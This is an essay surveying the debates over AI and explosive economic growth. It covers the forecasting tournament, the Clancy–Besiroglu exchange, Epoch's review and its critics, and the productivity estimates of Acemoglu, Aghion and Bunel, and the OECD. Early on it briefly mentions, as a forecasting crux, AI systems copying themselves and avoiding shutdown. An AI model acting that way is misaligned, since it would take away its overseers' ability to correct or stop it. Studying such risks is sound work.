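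*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project that brought together eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks, each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 among the skeptics and 31 among the worried experts. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and summarized the other side's arguments.

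Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse before 2100. A collapse meant world GDP below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

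By then each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The participants also did not expect the next few years to close it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to propose cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organization would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

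There is a mathematical reason why good cruxes are scarce. A person's belief in a catastrophe $C$ today has to equal the average of what they would believe after learning whether an event $E$ happened, weighted by the chance $p$ that it will:

$$P(C)=p\,P(C\mid E)+(1-p)\,P(C\mid \text{not }E)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the strength of their better cruxes with example numbers for one person on each side. A worried participant starts at 25% and a skeptic at 1%, and both think the crux event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, they move to 6.2% and 3.4%. If it does not, they move to 29.7% and 0.4%, further apart than before. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap is still 24 points. An event can be expected to bring two people closer together only if they also disagree about how likely it is. Likewise, if economists and takeoff modelers expect similar growth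 until 2030, the figures for those years are unlikely to settle their dispute about 2050.

The two sides also looked for different kinds of evidence. Worried participants gave the highest rank to questions about alignment, which is whether researchers can get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Skeptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects would not have changed either group's views much. That result doesn't carry over to the debate about growth, because a boom is direct evidence about whether AI can speed up the economy but only weak evidence about extinction.

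The participants' longer-term expectations bear more closely on growth. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly. Some expected that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people, and some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. Each of these views is also a reason to doubt explosive growth. Other parts of the dispute, such as whether an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone, have little to do with growth.

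### Why so few people changed their minds

The tournament's organizers suspected that participants were reasoning poorly. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when events will not prove them wrong for decades. They cite the fact that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Clancy instead thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to outweigh what people already believe. Either explanation could account for why hardly anyone changed their forecasts, and the medians alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

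In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether people they regarded as peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that surprising evidence had appeared, though conformity is also possible.

Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The Institute repeatedly surveys a separate panel on how AI will compare in importance with past technologies. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' most common answer moved from "technology of the decade" in the first round to "technology of the century" in the eighth. AI had improved a great deal since the tournament, so this change is weak evidence of whether either side's arguments had become more persuasive.

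None of this directly tests whether growth economists and takeoff modelers can persuade each other, because the Institute had recruited its experts for their knowledge of existential risks, and superforecasters are generalists. In the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters' median forecast of US growth matched the economists', but a superforecaster can reach that forecast from the historical record alone, without a model of the economy. A forecaster who predicts 3% because the world usually changes slowly has no model parameter to revise. Benjamin Jones and Davidson could argue about elasticities, because their disagreement over what AI could do for incomes came partly from assuming different ones.

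## 2023: the Clancy and Besiroglu debate and Epoch's review of the arguments

In spring 2023, the innovation economist Matt Clancy debated explosive growth with Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI. They wrote to each other in a shared document over a few months, according to Clancy's *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, and Asterisk published the result in June. Clancy was the skeptic, although he worked at Open Philanthropy, which had published Davidson's report.

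In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debated what would happen to growth if AI could match people at everything, which Besiroglu thought was about 80% likely to happen this century. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the annual rate of the past century for at least a decade. Assuming such AI arrived, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability near the bottom of the explosive range. He pointed out that ten years of 20% growth would bring as much progress as about 90 years at the usual 2%, and that 90 years had once been enough to get from covered wagons to rockets.

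They began with history. Besiroglu said that growth had sped up this much before, and that several East Asian economies had grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer countries. Clancy accepted both points as reasons not to rule out explosive growth. But he said that nobody thinks a sudden supply of intelligence caused those booms, and that American growth had stayed near 2% through the spread of electricity and computers. Besiroglu replied that neither invention could replace people in all kinds of work, so in semi-endogenous theory growth still depended on births. Clancy agreed that the theory implies this, but doubted that AI would replace people completely or quickly enough to cause explosive growth.

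### How many tasks machines have to take over

Clancy made his case with a simplified version of Aghion and colleagues' model. Inventing things takes a great many tasks, and nobody can skip any of them. Each task needs 1% more hours every year just to keep technology advancing at the rate that gives 2% growth. Now suppose machines take over half the tasks and do them instantly. If the displaced researchers sit idle, progress does not speed up at all, because the other half of the tasks take as long as before. If they retrain and join the remaining tasks, progress becomes twice as fast. With $L$ researchers, a share $m$ of tasks that still need people, and $h$ hours of work per task, the pace of progress is

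$$v\propto\frac{L}{m\,h}$$

If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, $m$ falls as fast as $h$ rises and the pace stays constant. Clancy thought this described the twentieth century well, since automation continued throughout it but growth did not accelerate. In this model, growth explodes only if automation is much faster than that or reaches every task.

By the same formula, progress at ten times today's pace requires machines to take over more than 90% of the tasks. Even then the boost would fade, because each advance makes ideas harder to find. The hours needed per task would also rise about ten times as fast, and the pace would halve in roughly ten years unless machines took over still more tasks.

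Besiroglu thought Clancy had made the bottlenecks too rigid, because more output from one task can partly make up for less of another. He estimated that if AI did 75% of all tasks, the economy might need ten times as many digital workers to get the effect of doubling all human labor. He expected increases at least that large, since digital workers are just computations on chips. Even with a quarter of tasks left to people, he thought output could rise between tenfold and a hundredfold. So to prevent explosive growth, AI would have to remain unable to do a large share of tasks, and automating the rest would have to take about a century.

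Clancy pointed to the historical record. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, and firms could in principle have built as many of those machines as they liked. Rising wages gave inventors a growing reason to automate the remaining work, and research spending rose greatly. Yet growth stayed steady, which suggested to him that Besiroglu's model was missing something important.

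Besiroglu then conceded that explosive growth most likely needs accelerating or full automation. Those were Clancy's two conditions, so they still had to debate whether AI would meet them. Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each did a narrow job, required expensive changes to everything around them, and had to wait for an engineer to invent them, whereas a general AI system could take over many tasks at once and developers can improve it by buying more computing power. He said that the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade, a 100-million-fold increase. (Doubling at that rate gives only a millionfold increase, but that is still enormous.) He expected developers to have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20%. Clancy remarked that the increase in computation so far had not sped up economic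 growth.

### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation. Robots might lag behind software. Where nobody has recorded how to do a job, an AI might have to learn it as slowly as an apprentice would. Crops take time to grow, and research has to wait for diseases to progress or for rockets to be built and launched, sometimes unsuccessfully. People may insist on human teachers, performers and judges. New drugs need trials, new buildings need permits, and plumbers and lawyers need licenses. Some intelligence also goes into competition in which the gains cancel out, as when rival advertisers both use better AI.

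Besiroglu answered three of these at length. On regulation, he noted that the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate it would fall 10,000-fold in ten years, so a government enforcing a ban would have to watch more and more people. The potential gains would also give everyone a strong reason to get around the rules. He suggested that the owners of AI might write the rules themselves, because workers whose labor had lost its value would have little political power. He still thought there were too many unknowns to be confident either way.

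On slow experiments, he imagined a world that puts a thousand times as much thought into research. Engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, design each test to yield more information, and replace some tests with simulations. He said a raw material can hold back growth only if the economy cannot do without it, better technology cannot replace it, and nobody can raise its supply even tenfold. He did not know whether rare earth metals met those conditions.

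Clancy replied that the obstacles could together prevent explosive growth even if none could alone, because each slows a different part of the economy. Output from the sectors without obstacles would become so cheap that it would hardly count in GDP. He also said the argument about regulation was circular, because it depends on AI being powerful enough to upend politics, and AI would not be that powerful if missing data or slow experiments had already held it back.

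In his last and most general argument, Clancy doubted that reasoning, including reasoning with growth models, can predict much about a world so far outside experience. If intelligence is too limited to predict far ahead, he thought, then even very intelligent machines may change the world more slowly than people expect. But doubt about models also weakens the case for a low probability of explosive growth, since the expectation that growth will stay near 2% is an extrapolation too. Besiroglu made a similar point in closing, saying that confidence that explosive growth will not happen is as misguided as confidence that it will. He suggested a probability between 25% and 75%, which includes his own 65% but excludes Clancy's 10% to 20%. Clancy gave no new figure, but proposed that they meet again once GDP per person has tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% growth and six at 20%.

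### Three routes to explosive growth

Besiroglu and his Epoch colleague Ege Erdil published their review of the arguments that September, with funding from Open Philanthropy and comments from Davidson. They count a single year of growth above their 30% threshold as explosive, whereas the definition used in the debate required a decade. They give three arguments for explosive growth.

The main one is increasing returns. If AI can replace workers and researchers, investment can increase every input, and output becomes

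$$Y=A\,K^{d}$$

where $K$ now includes the computers that run AI workers. The exponent $d$ measures returns to scale: at $d=1$, doubling all the machines doubles output. Let $r$ stand for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from the first section, which is how much technological growth each 1% of growth in research effort can sustain. Suppose the stock of machines and the spending on research both grow at a rate $g$. Technology then grows at $rg$, and output grows at

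$$g_Y=r\,g+d\,g=(r+d)\,g$$

If $r+d$ is greater than 1, output grows faster than the inputs that produced it. Investing the extra output makes the inputs grow faster in the next round, so growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu take $r=0.32$ from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' well-known study of American research, so $d$ only has to exceed 0.68. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an interview about the paper, Besiroglu says he finds this argument the most persuasive. He thinks it explains better than any rival theory why growth accelerated for most of history and then leveled off.

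The second argument assumes that technology stands still. Growth can still explode if digital workers are cheap enough, because savings then buy a lot of new labor. With labor's exponent at 0.7 and a saving rate $s$, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of one digital worker, $c$, satisfies

$$c\le s^{10/7}\times\$150{,}000$$

To estimate $c$, they suppose that an AI needs as much computation as a human brain, which they take to be about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 2023 chip prices, that much computation costs about \$15,000 per worker, and a saving rate of 20%, which Western countries have often reached, is enough.

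The required saving rate depends heavily on the assumptions, including when the AI arrives and how much of its work is physical. If the brain performs $10^{16}$ operations per second, which is at the high end of the estimates, each digital worker would cost \$150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. If each \$15,000 worker also needed a \$100,000 robot, the price they cite for an industrial welding robot, the required saving rate would be 83%. If equipment wore out at 30% a year, the rate would rise from 20% to 40%. But they also cite evidence that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, which would cut costs tenfold in a little over eight years.

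The third argument allows for some tasks that AI never takes over. Automating the others would raise output only once, but if the rise is large and quick enough, growth is explosive while it lasts. Suppose people keep a share $f$ of the tasks, machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest, and displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

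where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

| Share of tasks left to people | $\sigma=0$ | $\sigma=1/3$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=0.71$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 128 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times | 3,200 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times | 36,000 times |

Clancy's assembly line corresponds to the column for $\sigma=0$, though he applied it to research instead of the whole economy. So Clancy and Besiroglu, like Benjamin Jones and Davidson two years earlier, disagreed partly because they had different elasticities in mind. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an elasticity of one third pessimistic and point to studies that put it between 0.45 and 0.87. But those studies measure how easily capital replaces labor in the United States, not how easily one task substitutes for another.

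How long the rise takes matters as much as its size:

| Total rise in output | Spread over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 23% a year | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| 100 times | 58% a year | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| 3,200 times | 124% a year | 50% | 22% | 11% |

Besiroglu had told Clancy that automation would have to take about a century to prevent explosive growth. That overstates the time needed for the tenfold to hundredfold gains he was discussing. At an even pace, growth would stay below 20% a year if a tenfold rise took 13 years or a hundredfold rise took 26, though it could still be explosive in some years if it came in bursts. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least. They point out that machines will not do unlimited amounts of anything soon, since all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million simulated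 workers.

### Nine objections and their weights

Most of the paper is about reasons why explosive growth might not happen. Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each one is to prevent it, using verbal labels that stand for ranges of probability:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely (10–33%) |
| Land, energy or other fixed inputs run short | Unlikely (10–33%) |
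| Automation is slow | Unlikely (10–33%) |
| AI systems are too unreliable or hard to control | Unlikely (10–33%) |
| Growth happens but statistics miss it | Unlikely (10–33%) |
| Research gets harder faster than expected | Very unlikely (1–10%) |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | Very unlikely (1–10%) |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely (1–10%) |
| Physical laws limit output | Very unlikely (1–10%) |

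They expect governments to treat AI more like nuclear weapons than like nuclear power. Countries want the weapons badly enough that treaties have slowed their spread without stopping it. Besiroglu adds in the interview that the world spends only about 5% of its income on energy but 65% to 70% on labor, so a ban on AI would cost far more than the neglect of nuclear power has. The paper's main historical example is Britain, which from the 1780s banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Britain had dropped them by the 1840s. But Britain wanted to keep the machines for itself and never tried to stop its own factories from using them. The example shows that technology is hard to contain, but it is weak evidence about whether a country can decide to do without it.

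Fixed inputs have stopped an acceleration before. Growth rose about thirtyfold after the agricultural era, then stalled when population stopped responding to output. A statistical rule for rare events, applied to that single case, gives a 40% chance that a new bottleneck will appear before growth rises another tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu lowered this figure after looking at particular inputs. They estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the solar energy reaching Earth, and that cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land.

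They find slow automation one of the more convincing objections. A ten-thousandfold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of only 12% a year. But they think the process would take 30 to 40 years at most, because even the largest plausible gap in computing power between the first economically important AI and full automation would close in that time. They also argue that growth would be concentrated near the end. When tasks are hard to substitute for each other, the unautomated ones limit how much earlier automation can raise output, and automating the last few removes that limit. This argument holds only if AI eventually takes over those last tasks.

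Unreliable AI would have much the same effect as a set of tasks that machines cannot do, since people would have to supervise it or make the important decisions themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could well prevent explosive growth if people still had to do 25% of tasks and the elasticity were one third. They treat a preference for human work the same way. For example, people still pay to watch human chess champions even though computers play better. They guess that such preferences cover only 5% to 10% of tasks. On the measurement of growth, they cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added just 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014.

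If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Using the midpoint of each objection's range gives 24%, only slightly above Clancy's 10% to 20%. But Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the objections tend to fail together, because large numbers of intelligent machines that are good at solving problems in general would probably find ways around most of the obstacles. They therefore conclude that explosive growth is "about as likely as not", meaning 33% to 66%, if AI can do most or all tasks, and they call any figure below 20% unreasonably low.

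Clancy had ended the debate by suggesting that intelligence might be less able to get around obstacles than optimists believe, in which case many obstacles would remain at once. How well intelligence can overcome obstacles may well be a crux of the disagreement, but neither side proposed a way to measure it.

The overall odds are less clear than they first appear. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that both widespread automation and the explosive growth that follows it will happen this century. If the chance of AI capable of such automation is 80%, as Besiroglu had told Clancy, even odds of both imply about a 63% chance of explosive growth once that AI exists. That is near the top of their range and close to Besiroglu's original 65%. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, describes the odds as "about even" in one place and "slightly better than even" in another.

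Erdil and Besiroglu admit that their paper is "perhaps not very balanced". They looked harder for objections than for supporting arguments, but they found explosive growth increasingly plausible as they worked and answered some objections only briefly. They later revised the text without changing any of the nine verdicts. In the original discussion section, they called explosive growth plausible this century, both with and without the assumption that human-level AI arrives. In the revised section, they call it about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything, and leave the unconditional claim to a footnote. The revision makes their central claim more precise but does not bring their view closer to the skeptics'.

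### The knife-edge objection

In November 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published a critique of both Davidson's report and Epoch's review. Its main objection is that the explosive results depend on a "knife edge". If technology is constant and $d$ is exactly 1, output can grow forever at a constant rate. If $d$ is slightly less than 1, growth eventually fades to zero, and if it is slightly more, output becomes infinite. On this view, the explosive results follow from a convenient choice of exponent and are not evidence about AI.

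The mathematics is right about the very long run, but explosive growth needs to last only a few years or decades. With constant technology, the growth rate is proportional to $K^{d-1}$, so one can work out how quickly it fades. Suppose growth starts at 30% a year:

| Returns to scale ($d$) | Growth after capital rises 10 times | After 100 times | After 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
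| 0.95 | 27% | 24% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 19% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 8% | 4% |

If returns to scale are 0.95, just below the threshold of 1, growth slows over time, but the economy still grows at more than 20% a year after its capital has risen a thousandfold. Growth fades quickly only if returns to scale are far below 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument does not assume constant technology either. It requires $r+d>1$, so with $r=0.32$, $d$ must be above 0.68. Besiroglu calls this condition "fairly weak" in the interview, because most estimates for the United States put $d$ at 1 or slightly below. If $d$ is 0.95, the return to research $r$ could fall by more than four fifths, to just above 0.05, and growth would still accelerate.

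The Foundation for American Innovation anticipates this answer and disputes the value of $r$, expecting the return to research to fall toward zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If the return did fall that far, the condition would again require $d$ to be greater than 1, and the knife edge would matter. The evidence for such a fall is thin. The Foundation cites the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, but the figure of 0.32 comes from the same study and already accounts for that decline. It also compares AI workers to migrant laborers in Qatar, whose wages are low because there are so many of them. That example shows what happens when one input grows and the others do not, whereas in Epoch's model, machines, workers and research all grow together.

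The critique is stronger when it objects to extrapolation. The estimates of $r$ and $d$ come from an economy where people do the research, and nobody has measured either in one where machines do it. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly concede that it is unclear how much today's returns to scale reveal about an economy short of some other input. The wide margin means their conclusion would survive modest errors in either number, but a bottleneck that the model leaves out could still overturn it.

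A related objection is that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. In the critique's example, a pizzeria gets more productive as it grows, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with those. In some newer growth models, a bigger economy spreads its research over more products, so adding researchers does not speed up progress on each one. These models are a real alternative to the semi-endogenous models that Erdil and Besiroglu rely on. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that semi-endogenous models fit the data on output and research better, but admit that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get.

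The critique also draws on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that TFP rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages. If TFP stands at 100 and gains 1 a year, it grows by 1%; once it reaches 200, the same gain is only 0.5%. In 130 years of American data, Philippon finds only one lasting change in the size of the yearly gains, around 1930, after factories and homes had adopted electricity. According to the critique, AI is likely to cause another. Growth would then jump and slowly decline again, and it could become explosive only if AI made the yearly gains many times larger.

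Even so, the Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to speed up science and thinks the rise in growth "could be quite dramatic". It struggles to imagine *sustained* growth of 30%, and argues that a faster boom would end sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold requires only one year of such growth, so a boom that took world output 31% above its previous peak and then died down would meet their definition without contradicting the critique.

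## From 2024: Acemoglu's estimate and the economists who disputed it

Epoch's review and its critics argued about AI that could do nearly everything. In spring 2024 Daron Acemoglu took up the narrower question of how much AI would add to American productivity over the next ten years. He was responding to forecasts from Goldman Sachs and the McKinsey Global Institute. Goldman expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, and McKinsey expected AI and other automation to add 1.5 to 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in rich countries. Acemoglu estimated a total gain of 0.66% over the decade. Other economists soon put different numbers into the same formula, and one pair got a result ten times as large.

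### One formula, four inputs

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) describes four ways AI can raise productivity: taking over tasks from people, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving machines that already do a task, and creating new tasks. Acemoglu estimates the effects of the first two.

To get from single tasks to the whole economy, he uses a result called Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. It says that a small improvement in one task raises TFP by the size of the improvement times the task's share of GDP. If reviewing documents makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. For many tasks, one adds up the effects:

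$$\Delta\ln \text{TFP}=\sum_i (\text{GDP share of task } i)\times(\text{cost saving in task } i)$$

Workers and machines will also move between tasks as prices change, but Acemoglu can ignore this under the theorem. In a competitive economy, workers and machines are already where they are worth most, so moving them after a small change gains almost nothing. The shortcut gets less accurate as the change gets larger.

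For AI, the sum reduces to four numbers multiplied together:

$$0.20\times0.23\times0.27\times0.535=0.0066$$

The 20% is the share of the economy exposed to AI. Acemoglu derived it from work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate how much of each of 19,265 tasks in a US database of occupations AI could do. The ratings included what AI could do with software that developers might later build on language models. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. Weighted by wages, the exposed tasks made up 20% of the total, which he took as their share of GDP.

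The 23% is the share of exposed tasks in which using AI would save money. It comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. The study compares the cost of building a vision system with the wages it would save. In one example, a bakery employs five bakers at \$48,000 a year each, who spend about 6% of their work checking food quality. Automating the checks would save about \$14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to build and run. Across all American businesses outside farming, the vision tasks that would be worth automating account for 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

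The 27% is the saving in labor costs when people use AI, averaged from two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT let people finish writing tasks 40% faster, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant made customer service workers about 14% faster. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, in which programmers finished a task 56% faster, because the task was so narrow and well suited to the tool. Labor makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed industries, so a 27% saving on labor cuts total costs by 14.4%.

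The result changed slightly before publication. The first draft gave 0.71%, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes from the draft's abstract and some later articles still repeat. The change seems to come entirely from the labor share. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who worked from the draft, report its labor share as 57%, and replacing 53.5% with 57% in the formula gives 0.71%.

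Acemoglu regards 0.66% as an upper limit, since the experiments covered tasks that AI can learn easily because success is clearly measurable. Diagnosing a patient or advising a client depends more on context, and often nobody knows for certain what the right answer was. He classified about 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and guessed that AI would save only 7% of labor costs in the rest, about a quarter of the saving in easy tasks. That lowers the total to 0.53%. Adding the programming experiment or assuming that AI gets cheaper raises it to about 0.9%.

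GDP rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when capital becomes more productive. If capital keeps pace with output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income. Acemoglu puts that share at 43%, which makes the GDP gain 1.75 times the TFP gain, or 0.93% to 1.16% after ten years. With a large investment boom, GDP rises by 1.4% to 1.56%.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

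In June 2024, Aghion and Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), took Acemoglu's formula and chose their own inputs:

$$0.60\times0.50\times0.40\times0.57=0.068$$

That is a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Since the formula is a product, the ratios between the two sets of inputs multiply to give the overall ratio of about ten. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes it possible to say how much of the gap each input explains:

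| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 0.78 | 33% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.39 | 17% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.06 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 2.33 | 100% |

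Different estimates of exposure explain nearly half of the gap. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from an International Monetary Fund study that rated occupations by the abilities they require instead of by individual tasks. They also cite a task-based study by the International Labour Organization that found 18.5% exposure in rich countries, close to Acemoglu's figure. So this part of the gap comes more from the choice of method than from disagreement about what AI can do.

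Combining a broad measure of exposure with a high saving also overstates the gain. If 60% of the economy counts as exposed, that share must include many jobs that AI helps with only a little, but the formula gives all of them the saving from experiments in which AI helped a lot. Acemoglu's threshold errs in the other direction by treating a task that AI can half do as one it cannot help with at all. The right answer for a given level of AI probably lies between the two. Changing only the exposed share from 20% to 60% would raise Acemoglu's total to about 2%.

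The second input, the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years, explains a third of the gap. Acemoglu uses a figure of 23%, which Svanberg and colleagues calculated at the costs of the time. Aghion and Bunel have a good objection to this figure, since using it for a whole decade means assuming that AI systems will not get any cheaper.

Aghion and Bunel instead use a scenario from the same study in which the cost of a system falls by 20% a year, which makes AI worthwhile for about half of vision tasks within ten years. They chose it because Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn of Epoch AI found that the price of computation falls by 22% a year. But a vision system also needs engineers and data, and Svanberg and colleagues found that the price of computation makes little difference to the result. Their 23% already includes a 22% yearly fall in computing costs over each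 system's five-year life. Acemoglu makes a similar point about other costs, and he gets only 30% when he assumes that system costs fall by 10% a year.

Neither figure is strong evidence about language models. Vision tasks account for only 1.6% of American pay, but Acemoglu applies the result to tasks that account for 20%, which he admits is "not an innocuous" step. Vision systems often cost more than they save because each firm has to build its own. If one system could do a given task for every firm in the country, automating 88% of vision work would be profitable. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that firms will share vision systems so widely, but they note that language models carry over from one setting to another much better. A language model that millions of people use is closer to that shared system than to one built for a single bakery. Firms still have to adapt it to their own products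 and records, so 88% would be too high for language models, but 23% is probably too low.

For the third input, Aghion and Bunel include the programming experiment that Acemoglu left out. They also use a later result from the customer service study, where the gain grew from 14% in the first month to about 25% once workers were used to the assistant. Allowing workers time to learn makes sense in a ten-year forecast. Including the programming experiment is harder to justify, because a gain on one short, well-defined assignment may not carry over to the rest of a programmer's job.

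Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points their median estimate, but they calculated it from a single set of preferred inputs. With the lowest plausible value for every input, they get 0.07 points a year, and with the highest, 1.24. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range.

### Electricity and computers as a guide

Aghion and Bunel also made a second estimate that doesn't use the formula. They looked at how much labor productivity, or output per hour of work, sped up during two earlier technological revolutions:

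| Technology | Growth before | Growth during | Growth after | Rise from before to during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points |
| Computers and the internet in the United States | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points |

If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. The gain would be temporary, as before, because growth slows again once everyone has adopted the technology.

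These figures are for labor productivity, so they can't be compared directly with 0.68 points of TFP. Multiplying 0.68 by Acemoglu's factor of 1.75 gives about 1.2 points of labor productivity, which is within the historical range. But both methods leave a lot of room for choice, so their agreement is only limited evidence for either.

The historical method attributes the entire rise in growth to the new technology. But Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from a war, and Aghion and Bunel remove only part of that recovery by leaving out the years 1914 to 1920. The estimated gains would also be 1.7 and 1.2 points, instead of 1.3 and 0.8, if they were measured against the years after each boom. Finally, the method relies on two technologies that are famous for having raised growth, which are not a fair sample of all the technologies that people once expected to raise it.

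The timing is even less certain. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to replace a central drive shaft with separate motors and then rearrange their machines. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains from AI are due about now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s. Acemoglu instead cites research suggesting that productivity stays flat for at least 20 years after a new digital technology arrives, and takes it as a reason to think that even 0.66% may be too high for the coming decade.

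Takeoff modelers would object to comparing AI with electricity and computers. Besiroglu had told Clancy that those technologies could not replace people in all kinds of work, so the growth they produced is weak evidence about AI that can. They are a reasonable guide to AI that remains a tool.

### Estimates in between

In *Miracle or Myth* (2024), the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief adapted Acemoglu's approach and got results closer to Aghion and Bunel's. They estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years, four to nine times Acemoglu's figure. This corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points a year of labor productivity growth.

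They follow the gains from one sector to another, which the four-number formula doesn't do explicitly. Cheaper software, for example, adds to the total gain by lowering costs for every firm that buys it. The Baumol effect reduces the total, especially if AI mainly improves finance, software and professional services and people soon have all they want of these. The loss is greatest when customers don't respond much to lower prices and workers can't easily change sectors. It shrinks if AI spreads to physical work through robots, because more of the economy then improves at the same time.

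Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have smaller knowledge industries and slower adoption. They project how many firms will use AI in their core business, rather than where AI would be profitable. In their slow case, AI spreads as fast as electricity did; in the middle case, as fast as computers and the internet; and in the fast case, as fast as mobile phones. Between 30% and about 60% of American firms would use AI this way by 2034.

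The OECD economists assume a 30% gain from using AI, near Acemoglu's 27%, but they do not multiply it by labor's share of costs. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and a desk, so the saving applies to capital as well. If Acemoglu did the same, his total would nearly double, from 0.66% to 1.24%, even though this input explains almost none of his disagreement with Aghion and Bunel. The OECD's argument is convincing for office equipment but weaker for a machine whose speed doesn't depend on how quickly the worker finishes the paperwork.

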